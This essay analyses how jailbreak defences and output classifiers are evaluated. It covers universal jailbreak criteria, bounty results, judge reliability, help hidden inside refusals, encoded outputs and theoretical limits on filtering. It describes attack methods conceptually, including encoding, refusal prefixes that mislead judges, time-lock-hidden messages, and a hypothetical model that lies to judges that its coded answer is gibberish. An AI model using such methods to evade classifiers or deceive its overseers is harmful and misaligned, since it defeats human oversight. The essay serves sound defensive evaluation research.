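Anthropic later based company policy on this argument. Its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes the protections for models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training make such weapons. The company expected these attackers to need dozens of queries over weeks or months, so it concentrated on universal jailbreaks. When it announced the protections, it said they "do not aim" to defend against non-universal ones.

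The report acknowledges that protection is lower against threats that need only a little guidance, and that a non-expert might quickly get a good plan from a model and then spend months carrying it out alone. Anthropic thought the second case less likely than sustained use of the model and provisionally excluded it from the main analysis. That may well be right, but it's a judgement about how attackers work, so testing the classifier can't confirm it.

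### How many questions make a "vast majority"?

Evaluators have to turn "the vast majority" into a number, and they choose different numbers. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) call a jailbreak universal if it succeeds more than 75% of the time in at least one of the domains they test. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) asked for one prompt that would get the model to answer all ten of its questions, each from a clean chat. Sharma and colleagues also looked for answers to all ten of their questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

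Requiring success on all ten questions is stricter than the definition. Suppose a strategy works on 90% of the questions in a domain, which is surely a vast majority. If the evaluators pick ten questions at random, the chance that it works on all of them is 0.9<sup>10</sup>, or about 35%, so a strategy that meets the definition would fail the test about two times in three. Attackers can adjust their prompts when an attempt fails, which makes this less of a problem in practice, but a score of nine out of ten still shouldn't count as a successful defence.

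### What 183 red teamers achieved

The ten questions come from the programme in which red teamers attacked Anthropic's prototype in 2024. Eight hundred people applied through HackerOne, a company that runs bug bounties, and Anthropic invited 405. Anthropic estimates that 183 actively took part, meaning they made at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. It also estimates from usage logs that they spent about 4,700 hours in total (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

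Anthropic offered up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions it answered, and paid out $95,000 in all. For most of the programme, participants could submit a report, learn which answers had passed the half-detail mark, and try once more.

Of the 113 reports they submitted, none answered all ten questions at half the detail of an unguarded model, though nine answered more than six. At full detail, none answered more than five.

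The full-detail result probably makes the system look better than it was. Answers needed only half the detail to earn the money, so participants had little reason to keep working on an answer once it had passed. The half-detail results may make the system look worse than it was, because some participants scored well with long, rambling answers that Sharma and colleagues think were much less useful than their scores suggest.

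At half detail, the claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak depends partly on the cut-off. A report with eight of the ten answers would exceed the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues use. At full detail, the claim is much better supported, because half of the questions is not a vast majority.

The prototype did badly under the strict standard. More than 30 reports contained half the detail of an unguarded answer to the easiest question, though that is a much lower bar than complete instructions that a schoolchild could follow. With its 44% refusal rate, the prototype would also have failed a rule like Wang and colleagues' 5% limit before anyone attacked it.

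### How partial success shrinks over many steps

Sharma and colleagues use a simple model to illustrate the value of stopping universal jailbreaks. Their best red teamer got full-detail answers to six of the ten questions. Suppose an attacker has the same 60% chance of getting full help with each step of a ten-step process. If every step requires full help, and success at one step doesn't affect the others, the chance of completing the process is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%.

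Their own version is kinder to the attacker, because it gives credit for partial answers. It assumes that the attacker completes a step 95% of the time with a fully detailed answer, 50% of the time with half the detail and 5% of the time otherwise. The attacker gets full detail for 60% of the steps and half the detail for the other 40%. The chance of completing one step is therefore

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.50 = 0.77.

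With an unguarded model it is 0.95. For N steps, the chances are 0.77<sup>N</sup> and 0.95<sup>N</sup>.

| Steps needing the model's help | Success with unguarded model | Success with guarded model | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 77% | 1.2-fold |
| 3 | 86% | 46% | 1.9-fold |
| 10 | 60% | 7.3% | 8-fold |
| 50 | 7.7% | 0.0002% | about 36,000-fold |

For fifty steps, the paper reports a median reduction of about 100,000-fold, somewhat more than the formula gives. For ten steps, the reduction is only about eightfold, and the remaining 7% chance of making a weapon is still worrying.

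Sharma and colleagues call the model illustrative, and its inputs are round guesses. If an answer with half the detail gave the attacker an 80% chance of completing a step, instead of the 50% the paper assumes, the ten-step figure would rise from 7% to 31%.

The assumption of independence matters even more. Suppose that 60% of attackers have a strategy that gets full detail on every question, and the other 40% get half the detail on every question. The average success per step is still 77%, but the chance that a random attacker completes ten steps is now 36%, about five times as high. A universal jailbreak has this effect because if it works on one question, it will probably work on the next. Assuming independence more or less means assuming that no attacker has a universal jailbreak. The model can therefore help estimate the benefit of keeping attackers from getting one, but not how likely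 they are to get one.

Real attacks probably fall somewhere between working on a single question and working across a whole domain. In Anthropic's later public challenge, people who had already got answers to seven of eight questions still needed at least three more hours for the last one. Their methods carried over to new questions, but only with more work.

Attackers can also retry a failed step, which this calculation doesn't allow. If they get one more independent try at each step, their chance of completing a step rises from 77% to about 95%, and their chance of completing all ten rises from 7% to 58%. With the same retries and an unguarded model, it would be 98%, so the safeguards reduce the attacker's chances by less than half. This assumes that attackers notice each failure and can repeat the step, which will often be false when the step involves dangerous chemicals.

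The model also treats all steps as equally difficult. If the attacker needs every step, this overestimates their chance of success, because the product of the steps' probabilities, for a given average, is largest when they are all equal. An attacker who is certain to complete six steps and certain to fail at four has an average success rate of 60% per step but no chance of finishing.

Requiring an attack to work across a domain overstates the defence's strength if the attacker needs help only with the steps on which the model is easiest to jailbreak. Only four reports answered the hardest question at half detail, compared with more than 30 for the easiest. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered. Including hard questions that attackers could answer from a textbook makes the defence look stronger than it is.

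### Experts, missing pieces and pooled answers

The argument for counting only universal jailbreaks depends on attackers knowing little, and it gets weaker the more they know. Some attackers need only one answer. A trained chemist, for example, may be stuck on a single step and know how to do everything else. In the first row of the table, the guarded model cuts this chemist's chance of success from 95% to 77%, which is little protection. The chemist probably does better than that, because an expert can recognise a wrong answer and ask again.

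Anthropic can reply that experts were already dangerous without the model and are far fewer in number. That's a fair point about where most of the added risk comes from, and a reason to accept a gap in the defence. But a test that counts only universal jailbreaks won't measure how large the gap is.

Attackers can also combine several jailbreaks that each work on only a few questions. Sharma and colleagues checked for this by pooling each participant's reports and taking the best answer to each question. Even then, the most successful participant got fully detailed answers to only six of the ten questions. This is good evidence against the worry that one person could succeed by combining jailbreaks, though it is again unclear whether participants had a reason to aim for full detail.

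Judging each report separately doesn't account for attackers who work as a group. Four reports answered even the hardest question at half detail, so the participants together answered all ten at that level. A group that shared its methods could have put together a complete set of half-detailed answers, though no single report contained one. The group would also have needed to know which answers were good. The red teamers learned this from Anthropic's grading, but real attackers would have to work it out themselves.

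OpenAI's GPT-5 bounty offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten questions, and $10,000 for the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. It seems sensible to treat combined attacks this way, as a real but lesser threat. OpenAI has since raised the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6, and says it may pay smaller amounts for partial successes.

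### Matching the criterion to the harm

The strict criterion suits harms that one output can cause or complete, such as instructions for a simple lethal device or working code that exploits a flaw in widely used software. With code, the attacker doesn't need the model to be reliable, because running the code shows whether it works. The strict criterion also suits a model that can act by itself. Wang and colleagues give the example of an AI system administrator that must never delete data, where a single lapse does the damage however competent the model was.

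The universal criterion suits long processes in which people depend on the model throughout, as Anthropic imagines a novice would when trying to make a biological weapon. For attackers with more training, the number of questions answered is more useful than a pass or fail under either criterion, especially if the evaluators also report which questions were answered. Someone who knows what information a trained chemist would lack can then check whether the model provided it.

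In June 2026 this choice became a political dispute. Days after the release of Claude Fable 5, the US government learned that researchers at Amazon had got past the model's safeguards. They had prompted it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. The government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

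Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* objected that the jailbreak was narrow, that no tester had found a universal one, and that recalling models on such grounds would essentially halt new releases across the industry. The company also argued that other models could do the same things. According to Fortune (2026), officials still maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous cyber capabilities. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) mentioned making sure the models can't be jailbroken as one way forward, but noted that perfect resistance may be impossible.

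Anthropic's argument that the jailbreak was narrow was weaker than its comparison with other models, because a narrow jailbreak that yields one devastating exploit is still a disaster. Anthropic later reported that three less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tested could write the same demonstration. This evidence comes from the company with the most to lose, but it is relevant to whether the answers were dangerous. The government lifted the controls on June 30, after Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time.

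Two proposals that came out of the dispute score a jailbreak's breadth separately from the danger of what it unlocks. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, would have the government also consider whether the jailbreak keeps working through long conversations and autonomous tasks, and how many people could obtain it.

Anthropic published a draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks that adds up scores for capability gain, breadth, ease of use and ease of discovery. A jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools gets the lowest rating, however broad it is. A technique that works on only one vulnerability scores zero for breadth, but Anthropic can still raise its overall rating for a single severe output, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

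## Who decides whether an output was harmful?

Most evaluators use a language model as the judge, because there are too many answers for people to read. This causes a problem when they test an output classifier, because the classifier is also a model that decides whether answers are harmful. Suppose a company takes the judge from a public benchmark and installs it as its output classifier. An attack counts as successful only if the classifier allows the answer and the judge calls it harmful. Since the two are the same program, they always agree, and the attack success rate is 0% whatever the attackers do.

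When the judge is also the output classifier, the score doesn't depend on how well it recognises harm. Suppose the model being tested writes 100 harmful answers and the classifier recognises 60 of them. It blocks those 60 and lets the other 40 through, then labels the 40 harmless when it judges them, so the evaluator reports no successful attacks. If it recognised only 10, it would let 90 through and still get a perfect score.

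A milder version of this problem is easier to miss, because a classifier and a judge can share a base model or training data. If a classifier misses 100 harmful answers and the judge independently misses 20% of harmful answers, the evaluator still finds about 80 of the 100. If the judge tends to make the same mistakes as the classifier, the evaluator might find only 30, and the classifier looks much better than it is.

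### Definition and enforcement

*Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) splits a defence into a definition of unsafe outputs and the enforcement of that definition. D* is the set of outputs that really are unsafe, and D̂ is the set that the defence treats as unsafe, which only approximates D*. Enforcement is whatever stops the system from producing anything in D̂. An attacker can beat the enforcement or look for an output that is in D* but not in D̂.

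To study enforcement alone, researchers chose a definition that couldn't be wrong: an output was unsafe if and only if it contained the word "purple". They fine-tuned three models to avoid the word, which worked on nearly all ordinary questions. When they added an optimised string of characters to the prompt, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time. A filter that searches the output for "purple" doesn't have this weakness.

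Enforcement is the easy part for an output classifier because, apart from bugs and late flags, the system can block whatever the classifier flags. The remaining problem is the gap between the classifier's definition of harm, D̂, and the true one, D*. Evaluators can't observe D* either, so they rely on the judge's definition, which is also an approximation. The test can therefore reveal the classifier's mistakes only where the judge doesn't share them.

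Kim and colleagues showed how misleading the benchmarks of the time could be when the same scorer both filtered and judged outputs. DecodingTrust counted an output as toxic if Perspective API, an automated toxicity scorer, scored it above 0.5. By that measure, between 32% and 92% of the outputs of five models were toxic. The researchers then used Perspective API as a filter, replacing every output that scored above 0.5 with an apology. Measured toxicity fell to 0% for all five models, and their scores on SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, didn't change.

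Checking for false positives may not reveal the circularity. The filter caused no loss of performance on ordinary questions and scored perfectly on the benchmark, but it would presumably have let through polite instructions for making a weapon, since they contain nothing toxic by Perspective's definition.

The judge from another benchmark, HarmBench, did much worse as a filter. It rejected 64.3% of one model's SQuAD answers and cut the model's F1 score, which measures how well its answers match the reference ones, from 51.7% to 16.8%. Rejecting the same share of answers at random would have cut the score to about 18.5%, so the judge was at least as likely to reject good answers as bad ones.

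That is partly because of how the researchers used it. HarmBench's judge is supposed to compare an answer with a description of a particular harmful request, and SQuAD contains no such requests. The same classifier was among the five that handled all the published bomb-making jailbreaks in the study by Wang and colleagues. A judge that scores well on a benchmark may still be unusable on ordinary traffic.

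### People and second judges

Wang and colleagues had people grade the bomb-making answers to avoid using an automated judge that would also be a perfect filter. They say that finding an automated criterion that rules out such filters is an open problem.

Human grading settles whether an output was harmful only for the outputs that people read. The researchers couldn't read everything, so they counted suspicious words in each output and discarded outputs with too few, or with so many that the model was probably repeating itself. They also discarded refusals and anything the defence had already flagged, then read a random sample of the rest. Some of their success rates are therefore lower bounds.

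The researchers' new classifier also helped choose what people saw. In one automated attack on the older classifiers, the search ran until the older classifier labeled an exchange safe and the new one labeled it unsafe. The researchers acknowledge that this method would have missed a harmful answer that both classifiers labeled safe.

A cheaper remedy is a held-out judge, one that played no part in building or running the defence. The defence is then no longer guaranteed a perfect score, but the judge may still make the same mistakes as the defence's model. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (Schwinn, Ladenburger et al., 2026) measured this kind of overlap by comparing four automated judges with human labels. Three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of outputs overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the outputs that all the other judges got wrong. If their errors had been independent, those figures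 would have been about the same. A second judge therefore catches fewer of the first judge's mistakes than its overall error rate suggests.

### Grading against an unguarded answer

Sharma and colleagues used a third approach in their red-teaming programme. They had helpful-only models answer each forbidden question, then used those answers to generate a rubric for the question. The rubric lists the information the answers usually contained and the phrases that would indicate it. A language model compared each red teamer's output with the rubric and gave points for the items it found. Finally, they compared the total with the average score of the helpful-only answers.

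Suppose a rubric has 12 items and the average helpful-only answer scores 9. An output must then score at least 4.5, half of that average, to count as a successful jailbreak for the bounty, or 5 if the rubric gives only whole points.

The threshold in the automated tests was 25% of the topics, so 3 out of 9 would be enough if at least two were harmful. A language model also had to confirm that the output answered the original question, and another check had to find that it wasn't a refusal. An output with 3 of the 12 items could therefore count as a success in the automated tests and a failure in the bounty programme.

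The rubric makes the judge less like the classifier, because it gives the judge the question the attacker wanted answered and a model answer to compare with the output. A deployed classifier has neither, so this judge could not simply serve as a filter for all traffic. That seems to be an advantage over a judge that only decides whether a text looks harmful.

But under the rubric, the helpful-only model's answer counts as correct. If that model makes a mistake, a jailbroken answer that repeats the mistake gets the point and a correct answer may not. An answer that describes a different method could also score badly, even if the method works.

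### Points without useful help

Besides asking for long, rambling answers, the red teamers scored well without getting much help by rewording the harmful question until it looked innocent. The answer then covered ordinary laboratory technique, but the rubric included some of it.

Length alone can raise a score, because a longer answer is more likely to mention any given item. Suppose each page of general chemistry has a 20% chance of mentioning any particular item on a 12-item rubric. One page earns 2.4 points on average, which fails the 4.5-point test above. Four pages earn about 7.1, which passes, even though a novice would not know which sentences mattered.

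Sharma and colleagues concluded that red teamers had mostly exploited the grading rather than the safeguards. They noted that none of the successful attacks put an explicitly harmful request inside a well-known jailbreak template. This supports their view that the classifiers were stronger than the scores suggest, although a developer has an interest in concluding that successful attackers exploited only the rubric.

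They acknowledge that the rubric could also err in the other direction, since it had trouble telling harmless knowledge from information someone could act on. An output that contains only the one detail a trained chemist was missing might earn a single point out of 12. The evaluator would then record a failed attack, even though the chemist got everything they needed. The same scoring rule can inflate the results of someone who collects textbook material.

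Automated attacks exploit scoring in much the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked twelve published defences, partly with programs that learned by trial and error to raise a score. For two of the defences, HarmBench's classifier supplied part of that score, so an output that merely fooled the classifier could raise it just as a real jailbreak would.

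In another of their tests, the program could choose both the prompt and the phrase it had to make a model print. It learned to repeat a string many times, because language models tend to continue a repetition. This got a high score but revealed nothing about the defence. Nasr and colleagues warn that automated raters, like any other model, are vulnerable to adversarial inputs, and they checked all their attacks by hand.

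They also ran a human competition in which software checked whether an AI agent had carried out the attacker's task. The software got some cases wrong, even though this check sounds much easier than judging whether a text is harmful, and human judges had to rule on appeals. Participants presumably appealed only when they had been denied a success, so appeals would have corrected successes the software missed but not failures it counted as successes.

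### How much a change of judge moves the result

Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, ran four automated judges on the same 596 answers, each labelled by three people. One judge was HarmBench's classifier, and the others were small general-purpose models given a short instruction. Precision is the share of the answers a judge flags as harmful that people also labelled harmful, and recall is the share of the answers people labelled harmful that the judge flags. Gao's figures imply that people labelled about 270 of the answers harmful. Combined with a judge's precision and recall, that count gives the success rate the judge would have reported.

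| Judge | Precision | Recall | Implied attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human majority | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

The reported success rate for the same answers ranges from 3% to 53%, depending on the judge. The low figures come from small, fairly old judge models, and Gao didn't tune the instruction, so a serious evaluation today should do better. But a reader who sees only "3%" can't tell whether the defence worked or the judge missed harmful outputs.

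Gao suggests multiplying a reported success rate by the judge's precision. This works well for HarmBench's classifier here, lowering 53% to 44%. It makes the low figures slightly less accurate, because they already undercount harmful outputs.

Precision also depends on how often attacks work. HarmBench's classifier wrongly flagged about 16% of the harmless answers in this test. With the same error rates on a system where only 1% of answers were harmful, the measured success rate would be about 17%, and precision would be about 6% rather than 83.5%. The real error is probably smaller, because most failed attacks on a guarded system end in a standard refusal, which a judge should label correctly. Still, attacks rarely work against a good output classifier, so a precision figure measured where they often work can't be used to correct its results. Gao therefore recommends measuring precision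 and recall on a sample of the data being evaluated.

A better grading method can make a judge agree with people more often. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on two sets of human-labelled answers, using the same 27-billion-parameter model for the five that needed one. The best judge, JADES, breaks the harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores each separately. It agreed with people 92% of the time on one set and 95% on the other. The developers of JADES also built the first set, but JADES ranked first on both.

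JailbreakBench's judge, which gives a single overall verdict, agreed with people 85.5% of the time on the second set, but calling every answer a failed jailbreak would have scored 78%. Mu's figures imply that about 30 of the 85 answers the judge called successful jailbreaks were not, and that it missed about 18 of the 73 real ones. The overall success rate based on its verdicts would have been 26%, close to the human figure of 22%, because the two kinds of error partly cancelled out. Anyone who used the individual verdicts to identify dangerous attacks or questions would often have been wrong.

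Schwinn and colleagues, however, concluded that judges do only slightly better than a coin flip. Their judges included HarmBench's classifier, which agreed with people about 90% of the time in the other two studies. The results probably differ mainly because of the choice of outputs. Schwinn and colleagues labelled only outputs that another judge, StrongREJECT, had already called harmful, and then balanced the sample so that guessing would score 50%. The filtering removed obvious refusals, which raise a judge's measured accuracy.

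The coin-flip figure therefore doesn't describe how judges perform on all outputs. But a reported success rate counts the flagged outputs, and people rated only 1,437 of those 6,642, or about 22%, as harmful. Labellers counted even wrong instructions as harmful if the model was trying to comply, so a standard based on real usefulness would presumably have left even fewer.

False successes also build up when an attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, the chance of at least one false success in N independent attempts is 1 − 0.999<sup>N</sup>, which is 63% after 1,000 attempts and nearly 100% after 10,000. One attack in the study made up to 10,000 attempts per question, and in one comparison it went from best to worst once the researchers corrected for the judge's precision. They recommend collecting several flagged answers for each question rather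 than stopping at the first.

Requiring several judges to agree makes false successes rarer. *MT-JailBench* (2026), a benchmark of multi-message attacks, compared the success rate reported using each attack's own judge with the rate when three judges had to agree. The rate dropped most for attacks whose own judges were permissive, so part of the apparent gap between attacks came from the judges. But agreement doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, since Schwinn and colleagues found kinds of request on which their judges were nearly unanimous and consistently wrong.

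Another problem with using a safety filter as the judge is that it detects unsafe content but doesn't check whether the answer did what the attacker asked. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that judging with a filter inflated apparent success by 41% to 68% on attacks that used encodings or computer code. On the code attacks, the filter and a judge of task completion differed by up to 40 percentage points in either direction.

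Evaluators can give a judge their own threat model, but the judge may not apply its definition of harm. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (Alloula, Licini et al., 2026) tested this with 13 judges. The judges could learn from new information, but they rarely changed their verdicts when the definition of safety departed from the one they had learned in training. An evaluator who tells a judge not to count textbook information as harmful should therefore check that the judge follows that instruction.

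### Help inside a refusal

Many judges stop evaluating an answer once they classify it as a refusal. StrongREJECT, for example, first checks whether an answer is a refusal and, if so, gives it a score of zero. This makes sense if the model stops writing after it declines, but it might decline and then keep writing.

As an extreme test, Gao put one sentence of refusal in front of harmful answers and left the rest unchanged. The three general-purpose judges then called harmless between 39% and 88% of the answers they had correctly called harmful before. HarmBench's classifier almost never changed its verdict. One of the two people who checked a sample of the altered answers was also sometimes fooled. *Safer or Luckier?*, an earlier study of 11 judges by Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), found that apologetic wording alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%, and that larger models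 weren't consistently harder to mislead.

This matters more now that developers train models to decline the dangerous part of a request and help with the rest. OpenAI introduced this approach with GPT-5 and calls it safe completion. *Jailbreaking Frontier Foundation Models Through Intention Deception* (Wang, Sycara and Xie, 2026) splits each response into a direct answer and any alternative help the model offers. It uses the term "para-jailbreaking" for cases where the direct answer is safe but the alternative is harmful.

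They counted the two kinds of success separately on 100 harmful tasks. Against GPT-5, their attack got a harmful direct answer on 12% of the tasks and harmful alternative help on another 51%. Against Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 25% and 34%. The older GPT-4o gave harmful direct answers on 96% of the tasks and harmful alternative help on none. A judge that counted only direct answers would have reported a success rate of 12% for GPT-5 instead of 63%, and would have greatly exaggerated how much safer it was than GPT-4o.

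However, 63% may not be the right figure. The judge checked only whether the alternative contained something harmful in relation to the attacker's goal, and didn't compare it with what an unguarded model would have provided. Some of that 51% may be the kind of general information that safe completion is supposed to allow.

Rubric grading could help settle this if evaluators applied it to the whole response, including any text after the refusal. Sharma and colleagues' automated tests wouldn't settle it reliably, because they count any output flagged by the refusal check as a failed attack, however many rubric items it covers. Their bounty programme, however, based payouts on the rubric score, so a response that declined the request and then supplied half the details could still have earned a payout.

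## What if the attacker can decode or rewrite the output afterwards?

An attacker who receives a coded answer will decode it, and one who receives an answer in a foreign language will translate it. To account for this, an evaluator needs a set D of things the attacker could do to a response R after receiving it. The attack then succeeds when

Assess(R) = allow **and** Judge(d(R), G) = true for at least one d in D.

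As before, G is the attacker's goal, and d is one way of processing the text. The set of these methods, D, always includes leaving the text alone, so adding other methods can raise the number of successes but never lower it. Choosing which methods to include is part of defining the threat model. The classifier may look stronger than it is if D contains only the simplest codes, but no classifier that reads only outputs can work if D contains every conceivable decoder.

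### Judging the text before and after decoding

Suppose evaluators make 100 attempts to jailbreak a system. The model writes 60 harmful answers in plain English and 40 answers in a code. When decoded, 25 of the coded answers are harmful and 15 are garbled. The classifier flags 57 of the plain answers, 10 of the harmful coded answers, and none of the garbled ones.

| | Judge reads the text as delivered | Judge decodes it first |
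|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | 60 | 85 |
| Harmful answers flagged | 57 | 67 |
| Detection rate | 95% | 79% |
| Attack success rate | 3% | 18% |
| Apparent false alarms | 10 | 0 |

The false alarms in the last row could make the classifier worse. If the company trains the classifier on the first judge's verdicts, it will treat ten correct decisions as mistakes and teach the classifier to let coded answers through.

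Counting every coded answer as harmful would also be wrong, because the resulting attack success rate of 33% would include the 15 garbled answers, which no one can use.

Human judges have the same problem with text they can't read. In their bomb-making study, Wang and colleagues let the judges use the original, undefended model so that someone who reads only English could grade an answer in Chinese.

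### Why a filter can't allow for every decoder

Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *LLM Censorship*, proved that a filter which reads only outputs can't cope with unlimited decoding. Their argument has four premises:

1. The developer bans text because of its meaning, for example because it explains how to commit tax fraud, and not because it contains particular words.
2. A reversible disguise doesn't change the verdict. If the developer bans a text, the ban also covers any version that the user knows how to turn back into the original.
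3. The model can apply any reversible rule that the user describes.
4. The filter reads only the output and doesn't know which rule the user has.

It follows that the filter must permit every possible output or none.

Suppose a model can produce only four strings: "tea", "rain", "chess" and "recipe", where "recipe" stands for a harmful text. The developer wants to ban "recipe" and permit the rest. But the user may have told the model to swap "recipe" with one of the others.

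| The user's rule | Output that means "recipe" |
|---|---|
| No disguise | recipe |
| Swap "recipe" and "tea" | tea |
| Swap "recipe" and "rain" | rain |
| Swap "recipe" and "chess" | chess |

A filter that must never deliver "recipe" in any form therefore has to block all four strings. There are 24 ways to rearrange four strings, and each output decodes to "recipe" under six of them. If the user chose one of the 24 at random, the output gives the filter no information about whether the hidden message is harmful.

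The general proof is similar. If the developer permits one string and bans another, some reversible rule swaps the two. The model can apply this rule, and the user may know it. The permitted string could therefore be an encoding of the banned one, so by the second premise the developer has to ban it too. This contradicts the assumption that the developer permitted it.

The third premise was doubtful in 2023, because models often made mistakes when following such rules. Glukhov and colleagues pointed out that a model with a tool for running code might satisfy it. The later version of their paper, *Position* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2024), gives an example in which GPT-4-turbo returned unsafe answers in encrypted form and other models didn't recognise them as harmful.

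The theorem rules out a guarantee but still allows a low error rate. Nearly all users who receive a text about tea have no secret rule for turning it into something else, so a filter that permits it will almost always be right. The 2024 paper acknowledges that its results concern the worst case, and leaves attackers with limited abilities to future work.

An attacker can also run the output as a program. For this case, the researchers use Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour falls into a banned class. They note that, strictly speaking, the theorem applies to idealised computers with unlimited memory. A filter can also block programs it can't analyse, though it would then refuse some harmless ones.

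### A decoder that already contains the answer

A user can easily replace "tea" with the single word "recipe". If "tea" stands for ten pages of instructions, the user needs a rule that turns "tea" into those ten pages. But a user who can write that rule already has the instructions and learns nothing from the model.

This is a serious problem for the theorem as a description of real attacks, because its proof allows any reversible rule, including rules like this one. Glukhov and colleagues similarly point out that users who ask for individual letters and then assemble them must already know the text they want to spell.

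An attacker who doesn't know the answer needs a rule that works on any text, such as a cipher, and there are far fewer of these. Suppose a model has a million possible outputs, ten of which are harmful, and attackers could use any of 100 rules. At most 10 × 100 = 1,000 outputs could then be disguised harmful texts. A filter that checked outputs against all 100 rules could block those and permit at least 999,000 others, instead of having to permit everything or nothing.

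Real ciphers can have too many possible keys for any filter to try them all, but this limit on computing time is a different obstacle from the one in the theorem.

Wang and colleagues' definition of a successful attack is useful for excluding decoders that contain the answer. It counts an attack only if the output contains technical information about making a bomb that is in neither the input nor the algorithm that produced the input. This excludes prompts that make the model repeat what the attacker wrote, and algorithms that search for an input that makes the model print a particular string. Both might work on a much weaker model, even one with random weights, so neither shows that the attacker got any expertise from the model.

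Their definition doesn't mention a decoder, but it makes sense to treat a decoder d as part of the attack algorithm. An attack would then succeed only if d(R) contains harmful information that is not in the prompt or the attack algorithm, including d. A table that replaces each letter with another contains nothing about bombs, so any bomb-making instructions it recovers must have come from the model. An attack whose decoder replaces "tea" with ten pages of instructions fails this test, because the instructions were already in the decoder.

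Evaluation is harder when the attacker gives the output to a second language model and asks it to fill in the gaps. The second model is part of d, but nobody can list all the information it can supply. An evaluator can instead run it with and without the guarded model's output and compare the scores. If it scores 4 on a 12-item rubric without the output and 9 with it, the guarded model contributed 5 of the 9 points.

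The condition can also exclude real help. An attacker might list ten possible methods and ask which one works. If the model answers "the seventh", the attack fails under the condition because all the technical detail was already in the prompt. But the attacker may have avoided months of failed experiments. Evaluators who use the condition should therefore count a correct choice between alternatives as new information, even if the answer is short.

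### A harmful answer that no judge could recognise

Wang and colleagues also describe a case that their own definition can't handle. The attacker writes a request in a code the judge doesn't know. In the same code, the attacker tells the model to claim, whenever anyone asks, that both the request and the answer are gibberish. The judge sees text that looks meaningless and asks the model for help, but the model replies that it means nothing. The attacker has the instructions they requested, but no judge without the code can establish this.

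The researchers couldn't produce a working example, but they thought the problem might become important with much more powerful models. It illustrates how hard it is to supervise a system that can do things its supervisors can't.

In an organised test, evaluators can require attackers to submit the decoding rule along with the output. The evaluators can then decode the answer and check that the rule doesn't already contain the harmful information. This doesn't help a company that searches its ordinary traffic for successful attacks, because real attackers won't submit their decoding rules.

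### When the filter has less time than the attacker

Cryptographers have studied what happens when a filter could find the hidden message in principle but doesn't have enough computing time. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that there are harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones, even if the filter also reads the prompt and runs for longer than the model. *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) is a revised version of that paper.

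The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The solver must perform a long series of steps, each of which needs the result of the one before, so extra computers don't help. In the standard version, the creator multiplies two prime numbers, p and q, to get n. The solver starts with a number r, squares it t times and keeps only the remainder after division by n. The solution is

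r<sup>(2<sup>t</sup>)</sup> mod n.

For example, let p = 7, q = 11, n = 77, r = 2 and t = 10. The solver computes the remainders 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16 in turn, and the last one is the solution. The creator knows p and q, so they can take a shortcut. They replace the exponent 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 with 4, its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1) = 60, and calculate 2<sup>4</sup> = 16. With a very large n and a billion squarings, the creator would still need only a few thousand steps.

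A language model usually chooses each token partly at random. Ball and colleagues hide the puzzle by replacing the random numbers used for this choice with the puzzle and an encrypted message, which look random to anyone who hasn't solved the puzzle. The resulting text reads like the model's normal output. Someone who knows how the model chooses tokens can recover the numbers from the text, solve the puzzle and decrypt the message. Unlike the encrypted answers that Glukhov and colleagues consider, this method doesn't require the model and the user to share a secret.

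The result depends on four assumptions. Time-lock puzzles must exist, which cryptographers generally believe but haven't proved. The model must be built to hide messages in this way. The measure of harm is also constructed so that a text counts as harmful if the puzzle inside it conceals something harmful. The person or program that unlocks the message needs more computing time than the filter has.

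The last assumption is very strong in the formal proof, where the time needed to solve the puzzle grows exponentially with the model's running time, so no human attacker could wait that long either. The proof therefore concerns harm that eventually shows up in the world, and doesn't directly describe an attacker decoding an answer at home.

A puzzle that took an hour to solve would be a more realistic threat. The attacker would have to solve only one, but a company that gives a million answers a day would need about 42,000 computers running constantly to check them all. It would also have to delay every answer by an hour.

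The 2025 paper acknowledges that its constructed models behave in a contrived way, and that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. But it argues that weaknesses that seemed artificial have become real threats before. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million through a flaw in Ethereum smart contracts that had seemed purely theoretical. This precedent is a good reason not to promise that a filter will always work, but it isn't evidence that anyone can get a commercial chatbot to hide messages like this.

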